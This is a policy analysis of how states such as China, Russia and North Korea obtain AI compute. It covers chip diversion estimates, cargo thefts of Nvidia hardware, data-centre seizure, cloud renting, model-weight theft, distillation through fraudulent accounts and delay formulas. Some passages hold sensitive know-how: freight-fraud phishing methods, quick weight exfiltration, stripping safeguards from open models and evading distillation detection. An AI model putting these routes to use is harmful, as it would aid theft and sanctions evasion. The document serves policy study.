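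Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after reports of a relationship with Alice Huang, whom some American officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. Beijing denies that she is a spy. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that the board reinstated him eleven days after he resigned, and that President Trump, citing the attorney general, said the authorities had no evidence that Jensen Huang had broken the law. The board's own investigation continues, and it has set up a committee of independent directors to oversee export controls.

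For years Jensen Huang had said there was no evidence of chip smuggling to China. On 1 December he told members of Congress under oath that some chips had been diverted there, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jensen Huang Says Nvidia Chips Were Diverted to China, Reversing Denials* (2026). Two days later he told a Senate committee that computers with Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China. He blamed leaks along a complicated supply chain and denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted anything, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling into China* (2026). Lawmakers said he had portrayed Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, as responsible for export compliance, but Teter told them he was not in charge of it.

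None of this proves that Nvidia broke the law, and Tsai (2026), in *NVIDIA Board Reinstates Jensen Huang*, complains of conflicting reports on whether it did. But a manufacturer earns as much from a diverted chip as from any other, so it has little commercial reason to look hard for diversion unless the government makes it.

The government has modest resources for enforcing export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency responsible, had a budget of about $191 million in 2024 and only around a dozen officers abroad to check on foreign buyers. The servers in the Supermicro indictment were worth about 13 times BIS's annual budget. The two departments say that prosecutors have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, and that penalties in export cases have reached new highs. Enforcement efforts have increased,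 but most of the brokers work in countries where American agents cannot make arrests.

### How much has reached China?

Smuggling into China is the best-measured case, partly because of these prosecutions and partly because selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so dealers there will talk to reporters. Epoch AI estimates the total both from chips leaving lawful supply chains and from chips reaching customers in China. Nearly every smuggled chip does both, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

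To estimate how many chips were diverted, Epoch AI listed indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 that gave a number of diverted or missing chips, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The list totals about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, and Supermicro and Megaspeed account for nearly nine-tenths of it. Epoch AI then lowered the figure by assuming that the reports are about 80 per cent accurate, since some allegations will prove false or exaggerated, and then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling.

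The second adjustment matters far more, and it is largely a guess. Epoch AI assumes that about 25 per cent of diversion is discovered, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent (a footnote gives 10 to 60). It bases this on estimates that 25 per cent of tax evasion and 33 per cent of corporate fraud are discovered. It expects a higher rate than for some other kinds of smuggling because investigators who catch a repeat offender can uncover the earlier shipments.

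The estimate depends heavily on the detection rate. In a rough calculation, taking 80 per cent of 282,000 and dividing by a detection rate of 25 per cent gives about 900,000 H100e. A rate of 10 per cent would give 2.3 million, and a rate of 80 per cent would give 282,000. Epoch AI runs a simulation that repeatedly draws random values for each uncertain input. Its median is below 900,000, partly because Epoch assumes that only some of the chips in the two largest cases reached China.

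To estimate resales, Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. *Wall Street Journal* reporters counted more than 70 dealers in 2024 and spoke to 25 of them, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips. Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 dealers for 2024 and a wider range for 2025. Sales per dealer vary even more, from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Epoch AI raises the upper limit for April to July 2025, when the United States had also banned the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, and one dealer reportedly sold almost $400 million of hardware. It then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling.

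| Estimate of chips smuggled to China by the end of 2025 | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, from diversion | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from resale | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, blended | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| ChinaTalk | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |

The blend gives more weight to the diversion estimate, but its median is closer to the resale one because Epoch AI averages random draws from the two simulations. Both simulations include a few very high values, which raise the median of the averaged draws. Averaging also narrows the interval, because a high draw from one simulation is often paired with a low draw from the other. This narrowing would be justified if the two estimates were independent, but they rely on some of the same journalism, so the true uncertainty is probably greater than the table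 shows.

The last row comes from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which is less independent of Epoch AI's estimate than it looks because both drew on an earlier study by the Center for a New American Security. That study estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024. ChinaTalk raised its 2025 figure by 30 per cent, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e, after the Supermicro indictment became public. Another indictment could raise it by a similar amount.

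Even so, the lower end of these ranges is fairly solid and already large. Epoch AI's median estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's compute and a third of China's. ChinaTalk's is about a sixth of China's compute, mainly because its total for China also includes more than a million H100e that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### Could poorer buyers do the same?

Russia and North Korea would need only a small part of this flow. One per cent of Epoch AI's median estimate is 6,600 H100e, more than five times what Yandex's supercomputers had in 2021. North Korea might be able to buy 26,000 H100e with the proceeds of the October 2026 Binance theft. That is 4 per cent of the median estimate and less than a fifth of what the Supermicro defendants allegedly diverted. Both countries also border China, which supplies 88 per cent of Russia's advanced chips by value, according to one estimate that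 Allen cites.

But the Chinese figures depend on a market that neither Russia nor North Korea has. China has dozens of dealers because thousands of Chinese companies want chips and can pay for them, and a dealer who can sell in Shenzhen has no need to risk selling abroad. A Chinese broker breaks no Chinese law by selling to a Chinese company, but selling to North Korea breaches a UN ban that binds China, and anyone who supplies Russia may end up on an American sanctions list. Brokers would want a higher price for taking those risks.

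The Russian trade has also shrunk while the Chinese trade has grown. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling into China tripled between 2024 and 2025, whereas the flow of AI servers into Russia fell from thousands in 2024 to dozens in 2026 by Kodik's count. That count may miss many servers, for the same reasons that customs records do. Still, scaling the Chinese total down to the size of Russia's economy would not give a reliable estimate for Russia.

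The detection rate for Chinese schemes may not apply to poorer states either. Investigators found the two biggest Chinese schemes partly because of their size. Another broker's $120 million order was large enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia staff, although Epoch AI still counts its 2,400 chips as diverted. A poorer state would buy in smaller lots. Dealers told the *New York Times* of companies ordering 200 or 300 chips at a time, and with orders of that size North Korea would need about a hundred to collect 26,000 H100s. Each order would be easy to miss, but a hundred orders would involve many people, any of whom might be caught or talk.

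Epoch AI's cases all concern China, and Yle's and WireScreen's concern Russia, so the best guide to how North Korea might obtain chips is how it obtains other banned goods. In 2019 the research group C4ADS traced two armoured Mercedes limousines from Rotterdam through ports in China, Japan and South Korea to a ship bound for the Russian Far East, whose tracking signal then disappeared. C4ADS thought that North Korean cargo planes might have flown the cars from Vladivostok to North Korea. The 3,300 servers for a cluster of 26,000 chips would fit into a few dozen shipping containers, and North Korea already imports far bulkier goods, such as oil, in violation of sanctions.

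A cluster of smuggled chips needs spare parts and repairs for years after it arrives. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia would not service large clusters of these chips, and that outsiders don't know how well other engineers can repair them. China has many engineers who could try, and Russia has some. North Korea would probably have to hire engineers abroad or send its broken servers back through the brokers who supplied them.

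A change in China's policy would affect Russia and North Korea more than any improvement in American enforcement. Chinese dealers now hold a large stock of advanced chips that they may lawfully sell within China, close to both borders. If China joined a coalition, it could make those sales illegal and require dealers to account for their stock. Smugglers would then have to bring chips from further away and could no longer hide their orders in a large Chinese market.

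## Can chips be stolen in transit or seized, and how much would that yield?

A state that cannot buy enough chips might steal or seize them. Criminals already steal AI hardware from lorries and warehouses, but known thefts are small compared with diversion, and investigators have not publicly tied any of them to a government. A state could gain more chips in a day by seizing a large data centre on its own territory than thieves have taken in years.

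### What thieves have taken

In December 2024 thieves took $7.04 million worth of Nvidia chips in Burlingame, California, a day before the chips were due at a Supermicro plant in San Jose. *As Bay Area tech companies rake in billions* reports that federal prosecutors have charged six suspected members of a crew linked to this and other thefts, totaling $22 million over five years. In July 2025 someone drove a trailer with about $15 million worth of Apple products and semiconductors out of a lot in Reno, Nevada, according to FreightWaves' *Semi-trailer with $15M in Apple products, semiconductors stolen in Nevada*. HotHardware's *$15M Truckload Of Apple Products And AMD Chips Stolen In Brazen Heist* reports that the load was largely AMD and Apple goods meant for shops, so much of it would have been little use for training AI.

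On 29 August 2026, a lorry with a food transport company's logo collected six pallets of Nvidia hardware in Oakland for delivery to Fort Worth, Texas. Brink (2026), in *$11.4 million in NVIDIA hardware vanishes during shipment from California to Texas*, reports that the lorry made several long stops before investigators lost its trail in Southern California. Police have not confirmed the reported $11.4 million value or said what the pallets contained. The victim went to the police on 13 September, 15 days after the pickup, and by then the goods could have left the country.

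Some thieves may have started using force. Gerardo Pachuca, a freight security consultant, described two recent cases in California in which a car rammed the private escort behind a lorry carrying data-centre equipment. The lorries drove on and never arrived, and Pachuca suspects the drivers were involved. *Wired* could not verify his account because he gave too few details, but TechSpot reports that two other people in the freight industry had heard of the attacks.

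Deception is more common. The FBI's *Cyber-Enabled Strategic Cargo Theft Surging* (2026), a public warning issued on 30 April, describes how criminals use phishing emails to take control of a haulage company's computers. Posing as that company, they bid for real loads on websites where brokers advertise them. They then hire a driver, who may not know about the fraud, and change the destination on the papers. An accomplice meets the driver, moves the goods to another lorry and takes them away for resale.

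CargoNet, owned by the data company Verisk, recorded 677 cargo theft incidents in the United States and Canada in the second quarter of 2026, 26 per cent fewer than a year earlier. Estimated losses rose from $135.7 million to $304.6 million (Verisk, *Cargo theft losses more than double to $304 million in Q2*, 2026). A few very large thefts, mostly of metals and business computing equipment, accounted for much of the increase.

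AI hardware is still a small share of cargo theft. In the third quarter, computers and accessories accounted for 20 of 547 thefts, and food and drink for 94 (Claims Journal, *Verisk*, 2026). According to FreightWaves, AI-related theft may be rising only because companies are shipping more AI hardware, and many thefts go unreported.

### Are states involved?

David Warrick of Overhaul, which sells freight security, says international crime rings smuggle stolen AI hardware to countries such as China, Russia and Iran (Rogelberg, *Organized crime is building an AI hardware cargo theft economy*, 2026). Prices make this plausible, since one of Nvidia's workstation chips more than doubled in price on China's black market in the first half of 2026. But Warrick did not name a government behind any theft, and neither did the FBI, whose warning does not single out AI hardware. Olaf Groth, a professor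 at Berkeley's business school, said stolen chips might be going to China, but also said "we don't know where these chips are going" (ABC News, *$11.4M shipment of Nvidia cargo stolen in California heist*, 2026).

A state could buy stolen chips from a broker, as it does diverted ones, without organising the thefts itself. North Korea has hackers who could do the computer work the FBI describes, but it would also need accomplices with lorries in the United States. Stealing cryptocurrency is far more lucrative, and the Binance theft was worth as much as 550 loads like the one from Oakland. But that money still has to be turned into chips, while a stolen load may already contain them.

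### How many lorry-loads would make a cluster?

Nvidia sells many of its Blackwell chips in racks, cabinets that each hold 72 chips wired together as one machine. A Blackwell chip is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so a rack provides 180 H100e. A rack weighs about 1.4 tonnes by Nvidia's figures. Under the American weight limit, an ordinary articulated lorry can carry about 20 tonnes of cargo, enough for 12 racks if packaging brings each to 1.6 tonnes. A full lorry would carry 2,160 H100e, and thieves would need 47 loads to reach 100,000. HSBC analysts estimated in 2024 that a rack would sell for about $3 million, so a load would be worth $36 million.

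Older hardware takes up more room for the same computing power. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 170 kilograms in its packaging, so a lorry could carry around 100 servers, or 800 H100e. The table compares these full loads with two real thefts. The theft figures are probably too high, because they assume that the whole reported value was AI chips, priced at $30,000 per H100 in Burlingame and at the Blackwell rack price in Oakland.

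| Load | Value | H100e | Thefts needed for 100,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full lorry, 12 Blackwell racks | $36 million | 2,160 | 47 |
| Full lorry, 100 H100 servers | $24 million | 800 | 125 |
| Oakland, August 2026 | $11.4 million | up to 680 | about 150 |
| Burlingame, December 2024 | $7.04 million | up to 235 | about 430 |

Overhaul has tracked more than $150 million in losses of AI equipment since it began counting, according to Rogelberg's *Thieves stole an Nvidia-branded truck filled with just 20,000 pounds of sand* (2026). If all of that had been Blackwell racks, it would equal about 9,000 H100e, but much of it was other data-centre equipment. The Supermicro defendants allegedly diverted more than 15 times as much.

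One lorryload of chips could still matter a lot if the coalition set a low limit on training. A full load of Blackwell racks has nearly twice the computing power of Yandex's three supercomputers in 2021. It could exceed the training limit in MIRI's draft agreement in less than six days, but would need about 14 years to match the computation used to train GPT-6 Astra.

### Would anyone notice?

Unlike diversion, theft has a victim with every reason to report it. CargoNet recorded only 19 thefts worth $1 million or more in the third quarter of 2026, across all kinds of goods. Forty-seven full loads of racks would be worth about $1.7 billion, more than twice CargoNet's $718.9 million estimate for all cargo theft in the United States and Canada in the first nine months of that year. At one load a week, thieves would need 11 months to steal all 47, and the first few losses would probably lead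 shippers and insurers to change how they move racks.

Much smaller losses have already led shippers to tighten security. Some put satellite trackers on valuable shipments, scan drivers' licences or watch for strange vehicles near their gates. Some escort firms tell drivers to call the police as soon as they suspect someone is following them. Thieves also sometimes take the wrong cargo. In September 2026, thieves stole two trailers from the self-driving lorry company PlusAI, one with Nvidia's name on it, and found 40,000 pounds of sand that the company uses in road tests.

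A patient state might spread its thefts over several years and countries. CargoNet does not cover Mexico, where manufacturers assemble many AI servers, or South-East Asia. But each load would still be worth more than three times as much as the Oakland shipment, which made national news. The first chips would also be ageing by the time the last arrived.

### What stolen racks still need

The racks in 47 lorries would draw about 67 MW before cooling. Blackwell racks need liquid cooling, so the thieves would also need pumps, pipes and a building designed for them. To train one model across hundreds of racks, they would need fast switches and optical cables between them. TechSpot reports that in April 2026 thieves allegedly stole 34,560 optical cables and 96 switch modules that were being shipped from Mississippi to Texas. Even so, a state relying on theft would end up with a mixture of parts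 and chip generations, which would be harder to run as one cluster.

A state that stole chips could download much of Nvidia's software for free, but it would be short of engineers who can keep thousands of chips working together. Even Meta, which has many such engineers, reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, most of them caused by faulty hardware. A state with stolen racks would have to strip some machines for parts to repair others. Manufacturers might also learn to disable stolen chips remotely.

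### When a government takes the chips

Seizure avoids most of these problems because an installed cluster already has power, cooling and a network. A data centre full of Blackwell racks uses about 0.8 kW per H100e, including a fifth extra for cooling. An 80 MW site would therefore hold about 100,000 H100e, as much as all 47 lorries, while needing less than a third of the power Colossus needed in March 2025. The host government would not have to hide the seizure, and could send police to take the site and pass a law afterwards.

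Russia did something similar with aircraft. When it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its airlines were leasing more than 500 planes from foreign companies. EU sanctions gave the owners until 28 March to end the leases. Russia banned the planes' export and let its airlines put them on the Russian register. The owners lost more than 400 planes, worth almost $10 billion, although AerCap, the largest lessor, later won more than $1 billion from its insurers in a London court. Those planes could have flown out in a few hours, whereas removing hundreds of racks takes far longer, so a coalition that waited for a crisis before removing them would probably be too late.

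The West also banned sales of spare parts, hoping to ground the fleet. Russian airlines kept most of it flying by stripping some planes and buying parts through intermediaries. Reuters found customs records showing that at least $1.2 billion of parts reached them between May 2022 and June 2023. Cutting off spares would put even less pressure on a state that had seized chips. An airline needs parts for decades, but a state with 100,000 H100e and engineers who could run them could match GPT-6 Astra's training in under four months.

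North Korea has also seized property from South Korean companies. In February 2016, after a nuclear test and a rocket launch by the North, South Korea suspended work at Kaesong, an industrial park just north of the border where more than 120 southern companies had factories. The next day North Korea expelled the southerners and froze everything they left behind. South Korea cut off the park's electricity, but it has since accused the North of running some of the factories without permission. Kaesong's factories made clothes and simple parts, and a large AI cluster would be much harder to run on North Korea's weak grid.

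A state could also capture a site across its border. Russian troops took Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in March 2022. All six reactors had shut down by that September and were still shut three years later, so capturing complex machinery does not guarantee its use. The defenders of a data centre could also wreck it before they left.

Governments have stopped ships and aircraft too. In April 2024 Iranian commandos seized the container ship *MSC Aries* near the Strait of Hormuz and took it into Iranian waters. In May 2021 Belarus used a false bomb threat to make a Ryanair flight land in Minsk, where police arrested a journalist. A large cargo plane can carry about 100 tonnes, enough for about 60 racks, or 10,800 H100e. Seizing one would yield as many chips as five full lorries, but the state responsible would be obvious. Carriers could then avoid its airspace and nearby waters, so that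 state would be unlikely to get ten planes' worth.

### Where should a coalition put its data centres?

The greater risk comes from a member that hosts a large data centre and later withdraws, since no coalition would build one in Russia or North Korea while they refused to join. *AI 2040* proposes offering countries data centres on their own soil as a reward for joining, which would increase that risk. A host that then left would keep a working cluster and any model weights its engineers could extract.

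The simplest protection is for the coalition to keep the chips in any country it doesn't fully trust below the number that would be dangerous if the government took them all. That number depends on the coalition's limit. If the frontier keeps advancing, a few thousand H100e in such a country may be tolerable. Under a long halt, almost any useful data centre would be too large, because MIRI's limit for unmonitored clusters is 16 H100e, less than a tenth of one Blackwell rack. A coalition could also favour hosts that depend on regular deliveries of new chips and have large assets abroad, and avoid sites within reach of a hostile army.

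Governments likely to join a coalition have intervened in foreign-owned companies before. In September 2025 the Dutch government took powers over the decisions of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which left carmakers short of parts, and the Dutch suspended their order in November. If the coalition kept all the chips in the United States and China, no other host country could seize them, but other members would have only a promise of access. Countries often want data centres at home because they do not trust foreign governments to keep serving them, so this arrangement would give them less reason to join and more reason to build a secret cluster of their own.

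## Can a state gain the capability with few chips or none?

A state that cannot import enough chips may be able to rent them abroad. It could also start from a model someone else has trained and so skip the largest computation. Both options cost far less than building a cluster, but they help a state approach the current frontier much more than they help it go further.

### Renting chips abroad

A customer who rents chips from a cloud company sends it data and a training program, then downloads the finished weights. The provider supplies the building, the electricity and most of the engineers. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes several Chinese companies that have rented chips this way. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for access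 to 15,000 B200s. Tencent's B200s are equivalent to about 37,500 H100e and would take about ten months to match the computation used to train GPT-6 Astra.

American export controls did not forbid any of this at the time. BIS, the agency that runs them, said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over the internet is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). ChinaTalk estimates that the chips Chinese companies rent abroad provide more than twice as much computing power as the chips smugglers have brought into China.

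BIS (2026) says a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round hardware controls. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if they know it will provide "significant" compute to companies based in China, Russia, North Korea or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers subsidiaries of such companies, and data centres that already have the chips and later take on such customers. Existing services have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

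Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100e, or a little over four Blackwell racks. A cluster that size would take about 40 years to match GPT-6 Astra's training, but only 15 days to pass the limit of 10²⁴ operations in MIRI's draft agreement. The rule would therefore stop an attempt at the 2026 frontier, but it is far too loose for a coalition that wanted a long halt.

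The rule does not cover data centres in the United States. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports an estimate by the Center for Technology and Statecraft that these provide about 13 per cent of China's remote access to American chips. ByteDance accounts for most of that. The Center expects it to be renting the equivalent of 60,000 Blackwell chips by the end of 2026, with a range of 10,000 to 200,000. BIS can do little about this because a sale to a company operating inside the United States is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 that would treat remote access as an export, but the Senate had not passed it by May.

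Russia and North Korea could not rent as openly as ByteDance does. American sanctions forbid US companies to deal with Sber or to provide almost any service to North Korea. Either state would have to use a front company, and the rule is also weak against these because it depends on what the supplier knows about the customer. Tan points out that shell companies can hide who owns a customer, virtual private networks can hide where it is, and a customer can spread a training run over several clusters so that no provider sees its full size. The rule counts data centres that share work as a single system, but an operator may not know that its tenant is also using someone else's site.

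Jensen Huang of Nvidia told senators on 3 December that there is "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and having them. That is nearly true while the contract lasts, but a provider can cut off a tenant in minutes, leaving it with only what it has already downloaded. Providers generally say they do not look at what their customers run, but they can, and American law lets the government collect intelligence on foreigners from US cloud companies. Tan thinks this is probably why Chinese companies prefer to rent elsewhere. A coalition that already had inspectors in every large data centre could require each one to identify its big customers, so renting may be the easiest of these routes to close.

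### Copying a model's weights

A state that steals a model's weights does not have to train the model itself, and the files are small enough to copy quickly. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in a little over two hours.

Running the copy takes few chips. That model fits in the memory of one server with eight H200s, or two servers with eight H100s each. Either setup is within MIRI's limit for unmonitored clusters. The 26,000 H100e that North Korea might be able to afford could hold about 1,600 copies. If each copy handled 50 tasks at a time, North Korea could run about 80,000 tasks in parallel. If the model could do useful AI research, running many copies would be the fastest way for a poor state to build a research programme.

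In 2024 the research organisation RAND defined five levels of security for model weights. The first keeps out amateurs, and the third should stop organised criminals. The fourth should withstand routine operations by the most capable states, and the fifth should withstand those states' highest-priority operations. RAND judged that no company could yet reach the fifth level.

Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Among other measures, it limited how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, so a two-hour copying job would take much longer and staff might notice it. The policy, roughly equivalent to RAND's third level, was meant to stop criminal groups and corporate spies. It explicitly did not promise to stop a state that targeted the company with new methods of attack or recruited an insider, which is the kind of attacker a state outside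 a coalition would be.

The best-known model leaks so far needed no hacking. Meta gave its first LLaMA model to selected researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on a public forum. In January 2024, an employee at a customer of the French company Mistral leaked a model that Mistral had shared early. Hendrycks and colleagues consider patching known software flaws manageable, but count insiders and ideologically motivated leaks among the hard problems. They also note that strict security makes researchers less productive. A commercial company in a race is reluctant to accept that loss, whereas a coalition that had slowed the race could insist on strict security.

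American export law no longer has a category for model weights. The Biden administration's worldwide licensing scheme created one for closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the November rule formally removed it. A licence requirement would have given the government some control over which foreign data centres could hold copies of the weights, though it would not have prevented theft.

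A stolen model does not improve by itself. The thief gets no training data and few of the methods that produced the model, and the owner will soon have a better one.

### Training on a stronger model's answers

In distillation, a developer sends a strong model (the teacher) many questions, collects the answers, often with the reasoning that led to them, and trains a weaker model (the student) to produce similar text. To get the answers, the developer needs only an account with the company that runs the teacher.

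Training on a stronger model's answers can greatly reduce the computing power needed. In January 2025 researchers led by Niklas Muennighoff at Stanford collected 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from a Google model, and used them to train Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight Alibaba model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. Qwen's score on a hard mathematics competition rose from 27 to 57 per cent, partly because the researchers also made it reason for longer before answering.

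DeepSeek ran a more direct comparison the same month, using two copies of a Qwen model of the same size. It trained one by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and is rewarded for correct answers, and the other on answers from its much larger R1 model. The first copy scored 47 per cent on the mathematics competition, the second 73 per cent, and R1 80 per cent. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond the best existing models would still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. Distillation is therefore a way for a state outside a coalition to catch up.

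Anthropic has published the most detailed accusations of distillation by rivals. In February 2026 it said that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that distillation and foreign compute keep Chinese laboratories within a few months of American ones. Anthropic sells Claude and campaigns for tighter controls, so it has an interest in this explanation. It gives no estimate of how much weaker the Chinese models would be without distillation.

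Distillation seems to supplement ordinary training. If each exchange came to 2,000 tokens, which is a guess, 16 million exchanges would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.2 per cent of what DeepSeek used to train V3. A state would still need a capable base model, which it could download, and Anthropic says that distilling effectively takes some minimum amount of compute. The state would also need access to the model it wanted to distil. Companies can look for accounts that ask thousands of similar questions, and several already hide their models' full reasoning. They cannot stop distillation entirely, because a patient customer with many accounts is hard to distinguish from a group of separate customers.

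### Downloading open-weight models

If a developer publishes a model's weights, a state can download them without theft or fraud. How much the state gains depends on how far the model lags behind the best closed models.

The best open-weight models trail the best closed models by only a few months in general capability. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the lag had averaged four months since January, on an index that combines many tests. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had reached earlier. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by this measure, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. These figures may somewhat understate the gap, because developers can tune models for well-known public tests.

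The gap is longer in hacking, which matters more for misuse. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October, with GLM 5.3 as the best open-weight model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an attacker must break through step by step. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi, a Chinese model whose weights Moonshot published in November, did about as well on three new ranges as Mythos, a closed model that Anthropic released in June. Neither model finished the hardest range.

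These gaps also limit what a state gains by stealing a model. If anyone can download a model of similar quality four to seven months later, stealing a released model gives the state a head start of only four to seven months. Stealing an unreleased model might give it a longer one.

A coalition could widen the gap by stopping new releases, but states outside it would keep the models already published, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Users can remove the safeguards from such a model. They can also train it further, as Yandex did for Alice AI. Further training takes much less compute than training a model from scratch.

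Commercial pressure may slow the release of downloadable models before any treaty does. Anthropic wrote in May that Chinese laboratories seemed to be keeping their best models to themselves. Moonshot did publish Kimi K3.1 Pro, but only a month after it began selling access. A state that relied on downloads would have no way to make foreign companies keep releasing models.

### Buying Chinese chips

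Huawei's chips are the obvious alternative to Nvidia's, and American officials cannot simply block their shipment. But Huawei makes few of them. Anthropic cites an analysis of both companies' plans that projects Huawei's output at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, measured by total processing performance. China also cannot yet make high-bandwidth memory in large quantities. Tan describes a severe shortage of Chinese AI chips for export.

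China could still supply a small customer. Suppose Nvidia sold 10 million H100e in 2026, out of roughly 15 million added worldwide. Huawei's output, at 4 per cent of Nvidia's, would be 400,000, and a cluster of 26,000 would take less than four weeks of its production. Chinese companies would have to wait a little longer for their own chips. Supply therefore depends mainly on China's willingness, which might change if Beijing saw an advantage in arming Russia or fell out with the coalition.

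Huawei chips would take the buyer more work to use than Nvidia chips, because Huawei's software is less mature. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei chips, failed repeatedly and gone back to Nvidia. Huawei's own engineers, however, had reported in May 2025 that they had trained a model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 of the company's chips. A Russian or North Korean buyer would probably need some of those engineers as well as the chips.

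### Hiring researchers

Staff at a leading laboratory know much that never appears in a paper, such as which experiments failed, how to prepare the data and how to keep a large training run from going wrong. If recruiting one of them made a state's training three times as efficient, the effect would be the same as tripling its chips.

Money alone may not attract such people to Russia or North Korea. Meta offered some researchers packages worth more than $100 million in 2025, which they could accept without risking prosecution or living under sanctions. But a state could pay someone to work remotely, or to stay in their current job and copy documents. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and the systems that link them. While at Google he secretly took roles at technology companies in China,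 and founded one himself.

A coalition might make it easier for outside states to recruit AI specialists. A long halt like the one MIRI proposes would end the work of thousands of them, and some would be angry or short of money. The Soviet Union's collapse had a similar effect on weapons scientists. In late 1992 Russian security officers stopped dozens of missile specialists at a Moscow airport on their way to North Korea. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia then set up a centre in Moscow that paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. A coalition could fund safety research in the same way, and its members could forbid their citizens to help foreign projects.

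A few experts could not replace a laboratory. They would still need chips for experiments, and their knowledge would go out of date once they lost touch with colleagues at the frontier. They would be most valuable to a state that already had a mid-sized cluster of chips and was using it badly.

### How long does denying chips work?

Denying a state chips mainly delays capabilities for which it must train its own models, and the delay is temporary because better methods keep reducing the compute required.

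A simple formula gives its length. Let C be the compute that a dangerous capability needs today, and H the compute that the state can muster. Each year the need falls by a factor g, while the state's compute grows by a factor h. After t years the state needs C/gᵗ and has H × hᵗ. The two are equal when (g × h)ᵗ = C/H, so the delay in years is

t = ln(C/H) / ln(g × h).

Suppose a state has a thousandth of the compute it needs, and the amount needed falls threefold a year. If the state's compute stays the same (h = 1), the delay is about 6.3 years. If it spends the same amount on chips every year, it can expect h to be about 1.3, because the price of computing falls by about a quarter annually. That shortens the delay to 5.1 years. If the coalition stops all new supplies and a quarter of the state's chips fail each year, h is 0.75 and the delay grows to 8.5 years.

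The delay depends heavily on g, and estimates of g vary. In 2024 Epoch AI compared language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which makes g about 2.8. Its range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, which puts g between 1.8 and 5.3. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that g had reached about 4.

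Gundlach and colleagues at MIT found a much lower figure for small models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They started from an estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They then removed important innovations from a small modern model to measure each one's contribution. These experiments and results from other papers explained less than a hundredfold gain, equivalent to a g of at most about 1.5. Most of the remaining gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older type of network, with the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The transformer's advantage grows with compute, so a developer with little compute benefits less from it.

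The table shows the delay in years when the state's compute stays constant.

| Compute needed, as a multiple of what the state has | g = 1.5 | g = 3 | g = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.7 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 11.4 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 17.0 | 6.3 | 5.0 |

Better enforcement has diminishing returns. At g = 3, halving a state's chips adds only about seven and a half months of delay, whether it started with a thousand or a hundred thousand. Slowing algorithmic progress adds much more delay. If g falls from 3 to 1.5, a state with a thousandth of the necessary compute is delayed by more than ten additional years.

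### Does the formula fit past models?

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 Google chips for a week. In January 2026 the programmer Andrej Karpathy trained a model that matched it on a standard set of tests, using eight H100s for three hours. Counting both sets of chips at their peak speed, the compute needed fell about 27-fold in seven years, or by a factor of 1.6 a year. With g = 3, the formula would have predicted that this drop would take three years. Nobody was racing to rebuild GPT-2, so someone could probably have matched it with this little compute sooner, but the result fits the low MIT figure for small models.

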